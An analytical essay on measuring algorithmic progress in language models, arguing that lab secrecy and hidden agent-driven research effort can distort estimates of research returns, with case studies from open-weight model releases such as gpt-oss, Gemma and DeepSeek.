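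According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. "Conclusively" is too strong for an extrapolation from such small models. A reader of Byrnes's essay also doubted that Ho and colleagues had confused scale with progress. The reader argued that Ho's data include transformers of different sizes from different years, so if later transformers were no better than earlier ones at the same compute, the fit should show no progress after 2018. The reader conceded that size and date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

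Gundlach and colleagues omit less widely known innovations and anything after early 2023. They note that they may also have missed algorithms that reduce performance at small scales but improve it at large ones. A university laboratory would probably discard such an algorithm, while a company with a large training budget could discover its value and keep it secret.

### Public recipes and public data

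Patel and Han's experiment, from September 2026, covers later methods and varies the training data too. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its developers filtered it with a classifier trained to recognize useful text. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at one level of compute, and some at several levels up to 10¹⁹ operations. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by their losses on a fixed text.

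The gains of 3.7-fold from recipes and 12.0-fold from data, both for 10¹⁹ operations, do not multiply. Their product is 44, but replacing both the recipe and the data gained about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add up in benchmark scores need not multiply when converted into compute.

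The results are also noisy. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, did worse than GPT-2's at the highest budget, and the Pile, a deliberately varied collection of text, did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once. They expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars because they could tune only a few training settings.

The experiment includes no private recipes because Patel and Han needed each recipe's details to train the models. The 3.7-fold gain therefore measures how far public knowledge advanced between GPT-2 and OLMo 2. The result would have been the same even if OpenAI had a secret recipe in 2025 that was ten times as efficient as OLMo 2's.

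The data are public too, and most of the collections are drawn from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or material written by paid experts. Labs may have made private advances in both data and recipes, so the ratio of roughly 3 to 1 in favour of data may not hold inside the labs.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The value of recipes may also change with scale, since Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible. Their examples include mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and more stable normalization. GPT-3's training used about 30,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, so their experiment could easily miss such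 benefits.

### A tally of known innovations

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published by Byrnes in February 2026, estimates an improvement of about 10-fold since 2018 from changes to the core learning algorithm alone. Byrnes ran no experiments and instead combined measurements by Gundlach and colleagues with guesses about what they left out. He puts methods for handling long inputs in a separate category, which he considers very important but cannot quantify. That category includes latent attention, so his estimate leaves out one of the main architectural differences between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

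Byrnes checked his estimate against nanochat, a model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, hardware-specific optimization for 2.5 and better data for 8. These guesses multiply to 600, but many other sets of numbers would too, so the check shows only that his estimate is possible.

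A reader replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. The reader said that Claude had written most of the comment, with many corrections. The comment listed 15 untested innovations from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some were architectural, such as latent attention, routing among hundreds of small experts, and DeepSeek's method of spreading work among them. Others concerned training, such as predicting several tokens at once, rephrasing the training text with a language model, and a version of an optimizer called Muon. The reader estimated the gain from Muon at about 2-fold but gave no figures for the other items, several of which mainly save memory or affect later training.

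A member of Gundlach's team replied that their paper, like the one by Ho and colleagues, covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023. The team knew about latent attention, Muon, methods for long inputs and reinforcement learning, and considered them important, but left them outside the paper's scope. This is a fair defence, but it means the paper's results do not measure progress after mid-2023.

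The reader could compile this list because DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same for GPT-5 or Claude, so Byrnes's allowance for untested techniques is based on what more open developers disclosed.

The same reader pointed to a case in which a closed lab may have been ahead. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Gopher matched two families of open models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader found no algorithm in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that the data could explain it, because DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, but he also thought undisclosed methods or better tuning were plausible. Although DeepMind had reported Gopher's size and described its data, outsiders could not tell whether the difference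 came from a secret method or better text.

### What each study would miss

The table shows what would happen to each estimate if a frontier lab had secretly used a much better architecture since 2023.

| Study | Evidence | Effect of an unpublished architecture |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Results of 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | The trend ends too early to include it. In a later version, the gain would appear only if the lab reported the model's perplexity, size and amount of training data, and it would be mixed with gains from better data. |
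| Gundlach and colleagues | Known components up to early 2023, in models of up to 29 million parameters | The estimate stays the same. If the advantage appears only at large scale, a test this small could miss it even after publication. |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and public data, 2019 to 2025, at up to 10¹⁹ operations | The gain from recipes stays at 3.7, so recipes may look less important relative to data than they are inside the lab. |
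| Byrnes | Published measurements and informed guesses up to early 2026 | The total leaves it out, because the allowance for untested techniques rests on ones that readers could name. |

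## How can missing publications make progress look slower than it is?

A secret architecture at a frontier lab would leave most of these estimates unchanged. Whether that makes progress falsely appear to slow depends on how secrecy changes over time. If labs had always withheld the same share of their ideas, outsiders would undercount the ideas but could still see whether discoveries were becoming rarer. They could misjudge the trend if labs withhold a growing share, release ideas late or keep the best ones secret. A forecaster who compares the published ideas with the whole industry's research effort may then wrongly conclude that the returns to research are falling.

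### Constant, growing and temporary gaps

Outsiders can count only the useful ideas that researchers publish. This count grows at the same rate as the total only while the published share stays the same. Suppose researchers find 100, 120 and 144 useful ideas in three successive years, and publish half of them each year. Outsiders count 50, 60 and 72. They miss half the ideas but correctly measure growth of 20% a year.

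Efficiency gains multiply, so the effect of withholding some of them compounds. If efficiency doubles every year and labs disclose techniques worth half of each doubling on a logarithmic scale, outsiders see efficiency grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each year. Over five years they see a 5.7-fold improvement instead of a 32-fold one. Withholding a constant share can therefore explain why outsiders underestimate the rate of progress, but not why they would see it decline.

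When labs withhold a growing share of their ideas, progress looks slower than it is. If they have 100, 120 and 144 ideas in three successive years and publish 50%, 40% and 30% of them, outsiders count 50, 48 and 43. The public count falls by about 14% while the true number rises by 44%. Even a modest drop in the published share, from 60% to 50%, would keep the public count flat in a year when the number of ideas grew by 20%.

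Nobody outside the labs knows the share s. Disclosure fell between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, so the share has plausibly declined, but missing details in a model report don't necessarily mean missing ideas.

If labs delay disclosing their ideas but eventually disclose them all, progress appears to slow only in the most recent years. Suppose researchers make 100 discoveries every year, and outsiders learn of 40 in the same year, 30 a year later and the last 30 a year after that. An analyst counting at the end of 2026 would find 100 discoveries from 2024, 70 from 2025 and 40 from 2026, which looks like a sharp decline. By the end of 2028, the count would be 100 for all three years, and the apparent decline would have moved to 2027 and 2028.

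This moving dip appears when analysts date ideas by when they were discovered. If they use publication dates, a steady delay shifts the whole series later and leaves a gap only at the point where the delay began. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo would therefore have reduced publication of the affected papers for about six months, after which they would have appeared at the usual rate. The embargo alone could not explain a slowdown that lasts for years, but a delay that keeps getting longer could. Until the ideas appear, outsiders cannot distinguish a long delay from permanent secrecy.

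Labs also use new models internally before they release them, and this delay can hide a change of pace. For example, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

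In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. He thinks that argument fails once unreleased models are included.

The 1.9 figure measures capability, so it includes the effects of larger training runs and better data as well as any change in architecture. It also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth.

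### When labs keep the best ideas

In the examples so far, the hidden ideas are as valuable on average as the published ones. If labs chose at random which ideas to withhold, outsiders could assume that the missing ideas resembled the published ones, though they would still need to know how many were missing.

A lab most wants to hide its best ideas, because those would help a rival most. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. For example, if the richest people refuse to answer an income survey, the average of the answers is too low. A larger survey does not help, because the rich people in the larger sample refuse too, and nobody can tell from the answers how much income is missing.

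This kind of gap is especially harmful if a few ideas account for most of the gain. In Amodei's account of compute multipliers, nearly 13 of the common 1.2-fold gains would have to be multiplied together to equal one of the rare 10-fold gains. If a lab found twelve techniques worth 1.2 each and one worth 10, and the gains multiplied, the total would be about 89-fold. If the lab published only the twelve small ones, outsiders would know of 12 of its 13 discoveries but see only an 8.9-fold gain. Even an analyst who knew that one idea was missing would probably assume it was worth 1.2, like the others. Real gains overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so the total would be smaller, but the count of ideas would be just as misleading.

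There is some direct evidence that labs withhold information based on its value to rivals. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative for their conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such a rule is more likely to remove a fact the more useful it would be to a rival.

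METR was studying the pace of research in general, so the redacted pages don't necessarily describe a remarkable architecture. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, and a rival could learn as much from that as from a description of what works.

Labs may also hide which published ideas work in large models. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Only a company with a lot of compute can find out which ones work at large scale. Conversely, Ho writes that training a model with human feedback, or training it to reason, would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but both probably became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a lab finds that a published idea works only in large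 models and doesn't publish that finding, outsiders will continue to record the idea as a failure.

### An invented five-year example

The numbers in this example are invented. The true efficiency of architectures doubles every year for five years. Labs disclose everything behind the gain in the first year, then 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in the next four. These percentages are shares of a doubling, so in the second year outsiders learn of techniques that improve efficiency by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Cumulative research effort also doubles every year, and outsiders measure it correctly.

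| Year | True gain | Share disclosed | Gain that outsiders see | True r | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.74 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 1.52 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 40% | 1.32 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 1.15 | 1 | 0.2 |
| All five | 32 | | 8 | 1 | 0.6 on average |

Outsiders see 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3 doublings of efficiency, an 8-fold gain, while the labs have achieved five doublings, a 32-fold gain. The yearly gain appears to fall from 2-fold to 1.15-fold. The returns parameter r, the number of doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative effort, appears to average 0.6 and end at 0.2, although it has been 1 throughout.

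The false trend distorts a forecast more than the low total does. An observer who extends the last year's visible gain for five more years predicts a 2-fold improvement, while the true trend leads to a further 32-fold improvement. The error also affects forecasts in which AI systems take over the research. A forecaster who uses an r of 0.2 instead of 1 expects each doubling of cumulative effort to take about 1.7 times as long as the one before, when each would take the same time.

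Fishing-out could produce the same public figures if labs disclosed everything and their true gains fell from 2 to 1.15 as the easier ideas ran out. An outsider who has only the visible gains and the effort figures cannot tell fishing-out from reduced publication.

If labs delayed publication by two years instead of keeping results secret permanently, outsiders would underestimate progress only in the most recent two years. At the end of year five, they would know about all of the gain from the first three years, 40% of the gain from year four and 20% of the gain from year five. That adds up to 3.6 doublings, or about a 12-fold gain. Two years later, they would see the full 32-fold gain from the five years.

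The disclosed share in this example is a share of the gain, so it can fall much faster than the share of ideas that labs publish. A lab that holds back only its best ideas could disclose only 20% of its gain while still publishing most of its ideas. To outsiders, its researchers would seem as productive as before but suddenly able to find only small improvements, which is also what one would expect in a mature field.

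However, secrecy can't explain every slowdown. Progress in the nanoGPT speedrun slowed even though the winning methods are public. A shortage of easy ideas is the simpler explanation, although less publication by the labs could have contributed, since entrants also borrow ideas from the wider literature.

### Effort for the whole industry, output for part of it

The forecaster in the example counts the whole industry's research effort but only its public output. This mistake is easy to make because outsiders can estimate effort from hiring, spending and chip purchases, but they can't measure architectural output without knowing the architecture.

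If outsiders see a fraction a of the doublings in efficiency and a fraction b of the doublings in cumulative effort, they measure r × a/b, where r is the true number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort. In the example, a is 0.6 and b is 1, so outsiders measure 0.6 when the true value is 1. If a and b were equal, the estimate would be correct no matter how many doublings outsiders missed.

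Counting only the effort behind published work brings measured r much closer to 1, but still leaves it too low. Suppose the industry starts with 1 unit of cumulative effort and adds 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units over the five years, to reach 32. If the public share of each year's effort equals the public share of its gain, the effort behind published work grows from 1 unit to 12.4, or about 3.6 doublings. Measured r is then 3 divided by 3.6, or 0.83, rather than 0.6. It is still below 1 because the public total is smaller than the industry's, so the same amount of new effort is a larger percentage increase. In the last year, 3.2 new units add 35% to a public total of 9.2, but would add only 20% to the industry's total of 16.

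Published estimates of r depend heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with noticing that the usual estimates assume only 3-fold progress a year. Ho's estimate of 10-fold implies 2.1 times as many doublings a year. If the effort figures stayed the same, r would be about 2.1 times as high, which would raise an estimate of 0.6 above the threshold of 1.

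### Effort that outsiders cannot count

Outsiders could once roughly measure research effort by counting researchers, but AI agents now do a growing share of the work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. If agent and human workdays are weighted equally, counting only staff therefore misses 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays.

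Use of agents has also grown much faster than any company could hire. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the tenth who used agents most each used more than $7,000. Emberson estimated the recent growth rate from OpenAI's figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the top researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day by November.

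However, an agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimated success rates for agents working without human help.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In its September post, OpenAI said high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Agents may therefore add much coding and supervision but little of the thinking that leads to a new architecture. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks agents cannot do will become the bottleneck.

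OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, groups the company's measurements into inputs, process and outputs, a structure close to that of an estimate of r. The inputs include the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and a score on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index. None of these outputs measures architectural efficiency separately, so even a reader with all the figures could not work out how much the extra effort had improved it.

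In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposed to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its compute. The first of these measures produced the figure that drew the most attention, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

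A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by August, compared with less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. To produce these estimates, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal July records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

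An AI-led share of 26% does not show the total amount of effort. Total effort may not change if Claude takes over a quarter of the existing work and the staff do less, but it grows if the staff use the time for additional projects. Anthropic's compute figures might help to separate these cases, but they cover a single week in July, so they cannot show how fast the company's cumulative experiments have grown.

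Companies' public figures on research speed are also less precise than their internal ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR, which had access to both, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. A forecaster who read only the public version could reasonably have assumed a speedup of either 1.3 or 1.9.

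Hidden effort makes r look too high, so it can offset the effect of hidden output, which makes r look too low. In the last year of the invented example, outsiders see 0.2 of a doubling in efficiency. If they also miss the agents' work and see only half a doubling in effort, they calculate an r of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If they saw only 0.2 of a doubling in effort, they would arrive at the true value of 1 by accident. For now, missing the agents' work affects only estimates that include 2026, because agents overtook human labour at OpenAI in the middle of that year, so the studies of software progress that end in 2023 are unaffected.

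### Errors in the other direction

Secrecy can also make progress look faster than it is. Labs publish few of their failed experiments. If a lab tries 50 changes and publishes only the one it keeps, which gives a 1.2x gain, an analyst working from published research will greatly underestimate the effort behind that gain. Unpublished failures can also make gains look larger than they are. When researchers test many ideas in small models, a few will do well by luck. If a lab privately finds that those gains disappear in a large model, outsiders may go on counting them.

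Labs that keep secrets are also likely to duplicate each other's work. If five labs separately find the same technique, which multiplies efficiency by 1.2, someone who counts these as five different discoveries gets a combined gain of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. But efficiency at each lab has risen by a factor of only 1.2. The duplication also wastes effort, because four of the five teams could have worked on something else. Secrecy can therefore lower the industry's true returns to research even when plenty of ideas remain. A forecaster who measured that decline correctly would still be wrong to attribute it to fishing-out.

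Published ideas that nobody adopts inflate the count of new ideas. The open models of 2026 contain dozens of new layer designs, and many may never appear in a second model. Closed labs rarely say which public ideas they use, so outsiders find it hard to exclude the failures from that count. If labs stop publishing well-tested techniques while other researchers publish more untested ones, the number of published ideas can rise while their average value falls.

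Finally, secrecy encourages people to imagine breakthroughs, especially if they already expect them. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence supports rapid acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. METR itself is more cautious. It calls the redacted evidence informative, but says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it.

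These biases do not simply cancel the false slowdown. An estimate of industry-wide effort already includes failures and duplicated work, since companies pay for both. Unadopted ideas distort a count of papers, but they barely affect experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, which test components that developers widely use. Mystique affects only how people interpret the data. For a forecaster who combines such experiments with industry-wide effort, hidden work by agents is the main source of upward error in r, and that error was probably small before 2026.

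### Public-key cryptography from 1970 to 1997

Cryptography offers a well-documented case of important research that outsiders could not see. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a different key that decrypts it.

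In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal report that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept this work secret and did not publicly acknowledge it until December 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method of key agreement like Williamson's. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

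Someone who surveyed the published literature in 1975 would have found no public-key system and might have concluded that the problem was too hard, although Cocks had solved it at GCHQ two years earlier. Researchers outside GCHQ had to redo the work independently, and they had published the main ideas by the end of 1977. The public did not learn that GCHQ had found them first until 20 years later.

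The case may make secrecy look less durable than it is. It is famous because others rediscovered the ideas and GCHQ eventually acknowledged its part, and a discovery that was neither rediscovered nor acknowledged could not serve as an example. But AI researchers move between companies far more freely than intelligence officers could move to a rival agency, so an architectural idea would probably spread sooner. Even a much shorter gap could mislead people who study AI, since the three to four years between Cocks's method and RSA would cover most of the time since OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023.

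## What did open-weight releases and technical reports later show?

AI labs have released the parameters of some models while keeping others closed. These releases allow a few comparisons with published research, like those that became possible after GCHQ acknowledged its early work on public-key cryptography. A model's parameters and the code that runs it show how its layers fit together, so outsiders can look for designs that OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI used but the public literature lacked. So far they have found very little. Over the same period, Chinese developers that publish their designs introduced new forms of attention, expert routing and residual connection.

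### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives far more architectural detail than the GPT-4 report. The larger model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token. OpenAI describes both models as mixture-of-experts transformers that build on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it cites earlier work for nearly every component.

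Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts, and a router picks four of them for each token. The model combines their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the router's scores. Google researchers published this kind of routing in 2017 and used it in a very large transformer in 2020. Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not confirmed using this method in a language model, although a leaked account from 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model.

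The attention layers alternate between letting each token draw on all earlier tokens and limiting it to a window of 128. OpenAI researchers published this kind of sparse attention in 2019, and GPT-3 used a version of it in 2020. In every layer, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, which saves memory. Google researchers published this method, grouped-query attention, in May 2023. Rotary encoding, published in 2021, marks token positions, and a method from 2023 extends it to inputs of 131,072 tokens.

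The least familiar component is a learned bias in the softmax. In ordinary attention the weights sum to one, so a head has to take information from somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. In gpt-oss the weight on token i is e^(sᵢ) / (eᵇ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)), where sᵢ is the token's score and b is a number that each head learns in training. If 128 tokens all score 0 and b is 10, their weights sum to about 0.006, and the head contributes almost nothing. With b fixed at 0, this is the "off-by-one" softmax that the programmer Evan Miller proposed in a July 2023 blog post. A September 2023 paper on "attention sinks" introduced a special token with much the same purpose. OpenAI acknowledges the resemblance to both ideas, which gpt-oss extends slightly by learning a separate value for each head.

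OpenAI calls its version of the SwiGLU activation "unconventional" because it caps extreme values and adds a residual connection. OpenAI does not report how much this version or the learned bias helps.

Even so, the gpt-oss release revealed to other developers that OpenAI still used a six-year-old mechanism, the combination of windowed and full attention, in a model that comes close to o4-mini, one of its closed models. MiniMax, a Chinese company, had tried the same combination and given up because the results were not good enough. In a note on that failed experiment, MiniMax (2025) wrote that its team was "pretty surprised" by the structure of gpt-oss.

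### Grok, Llama 4, Gemma and Gemini

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-1 in March 2024. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the model is a mixture-of-experts with 314 billion parameters, and its pre-training ended in October 2023, about five months before the release. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) quotes xAI's statement that 25% of the weights are active on a given token. The French developer Mistral had released an open model with eight experts in December 2023, so Grok-1's general design was already familiar.

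In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, a model from the previous year. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reports that it has 268 billion parameters and, again, eight experts. DeepSeek-V3 already had 256 routed experts in most layers, so this part of xAI's design was behind the public literature. Musk expected to release Grok 3's weights by February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) reported that he repeated the promise that month, but there is no sign that xAI has kept it.

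*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the attention design of each major open release, including Llama 4, which Meta released as its flagship in April 2025. In Llama 4, three of every four attention layers use rotary position encoding and limit each token's attention to its own block of text. The fourth covers the whole input and has no position encoding. Researchers had shown by 2022 that language models can learn word order without position encoding, and the Canadian developer Cohere released a model with a very similar three-to-one pattern in December 2024. Llama 4 was also the first Llama to use a mixture-of-experts design, years after Google had published the method.

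Google has released its open Gemma models alongside the closed Gemini models since February 2024. *Gemma 4 Explained* describes the first Gemma as an application of Gemini architecture research, so the series may partly reflect what Google does internally. Gemma 2 had one local attention layer, which covers only nearby tokens, for every global layer. Gemma 3 had five, and Gemma 4 keeps that ratio in all sizes but the smallest. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* compares the 31-billion-parameter version with its predecessor and finds the two clearly similar.

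Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a more recent feature, the reuse of keys as values in the larger models' global layers. These models also apply rotary encoding to only a quarter of each key's entries. Together, these changes let the model store one full vector plus the rotated quarter, or 1.25 vectors instead of 2, which would account for the reported 37.5% saving in memory. The report cites a 2026 paper for the reuse of keys, so the idea had probably been public for half a year at most. Of all the components in these releases, this one comes closest to something a closed lab had before the public did, and it saves memory instead of training compute.

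Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter Gemma also has no separate networks for turning images and sound into vectors. A single matrix with 35 million parameters replaces an image encoder with 550 million. The startup Adept had released a model without an image encoder in October 2023, although Google presents the design as new. Adept's model did not process raw audio, so that part of Gemma's design may be new.

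Google's reports on Gemini describe the flagship models themselves, but only in a few sentences. The Gemini 1.5 report, from early 2024, identifies the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer and refers to Google's published research on the method. It also attributes the model's ability to handle inputs of up to 10 million tokens to significant architecture changes, which it doesn't explain. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as a sparse mixture-of-experts model too, and attributed part of its improvement to more stable training and better signal propagation through the network, again without details. These sentences are the most direct evidence in any of the releases that a closed lab has unpublished architectural methods, though outsiders can't tell whether the methods were new or were known ones that Google didn't name.

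### DeepSeek's successive designs

DeepSeek has published reports on its main models since 2024. *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*, a web summary of the series, traces latent attention to DeepSeek-V2 in 2024 and the bias method for balancing experts to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict several tokens at once, a method Meta researchers had published in April 2024.

In January 2024 DeepSeek published the idea of splitting each expert into several smaller ones and running more of them at a time. This keeps the computation per token the same but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. Choosing two of 32 experts allows 496 combinations, while choosing eight of 128 experts, each a quarter of the size, allows about 1.4 trillion. MiniMax (2026) tested this change in models with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, trained on 500 billion tokens. The score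 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, rose from 19.6 to 24.1, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.7 to 32.5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 39.8 to 40.2.

Most of DeepSeek's later changes reduce the computing resources needed for long inputs. When generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This cache grows with every token. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025, uses a small scoring network to select which earlier tokens the model uses for each new token.

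In DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) compressed the cache before searching it. Some layers merge the entries of every four tokens into one and select among the merged entries. Others merge many more tokens at a time and use all the merged entries. With an input of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per generated token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, although it activates more parameters. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* estimates the cache at roughly 2% of what a model with ordinary grouped-query attention would need.

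DeepSeek-V4 also changes the residual connection, which had stayed much the same since 2017. An earlier design, hyper-connections, replaces the single vector that passes from layer to layer with several parallel ones and mixes them using learned weights. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many such layers. If every layer amplified the signal by 10%, 60 layers would amplify it about 300-fold. DeepSeek therefore requires the numbers in each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. The mixing step can then redistribute the signal but cannot amplify it. *DeepSeek V4*, a web page on the model's origins, dates the first paper on this constraint to December 31, 2025, a few months before DeepSeek used it in V4.

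The company soon revised V4's design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) described in September, drops the more heavily compressed type of attention and shares cache entries between layers. It also divides its 40 layers into two halves. For attention across the whole input, the upper half takes its keys and values from the lower half's output, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to process a prompt. DeepSeek says this design was inspired by YOCO, from 2024. The model also has a lookup memory with 196 billion parameters, of which it uses only a few for each token.

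DeepSeek reports that the main cache now takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in its first model. A million tokens therefore take about 0.9 gigabytes instead of about 390 gigabytes.

DeepSeek attributes only part of its recent progress to architecture. The base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro's knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters, which the company credits partly to better training data. In the later stages of training, DeepSeek introduced no new algorithm and changed only the data and tasks.

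### Fixed-size memories at MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot

Linear attention replaces the growing cache of full attention with a matrix of fixed size, to which the model adds information from each new token. Generating the next token then takes the same amount of computation after a million tokens as after a thousand. But the matrix can hold only a limited amount of information, and new entries can interfere with old ones, so most developers keep some layers of full attention.

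MiniMax used this combination in MiniMax-01 in January 2025, with seven layers of Lightning Attention for each layer of full attention. In October it returned to full attention in every layer of M2. MiniMax explained that the hybrid had appeared to match full attention on the standard tests of the time and in its own small models, but that a larger version had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. The software for linear attention was also less mature, which made much of the theoretical efficiency gain hard to achieve.

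For M2 the company also tested windowed attention of the kind in gpt-oss and Gemma. MiniMax published the scores:

| Test | Full attention | With windowed layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translating into English with a grammar book in the input | 60.0 | 45.0 |

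A developer that tested only knowledge, mathematics and short inputs would have seen no loss. But MiniMax had added the windows to a model already trained with full attention, and found that later training could hardly change the attention patterns formed at the start. A model trained with windows from the beginning, as GPT-3 was, would not necessarily have this weakness.

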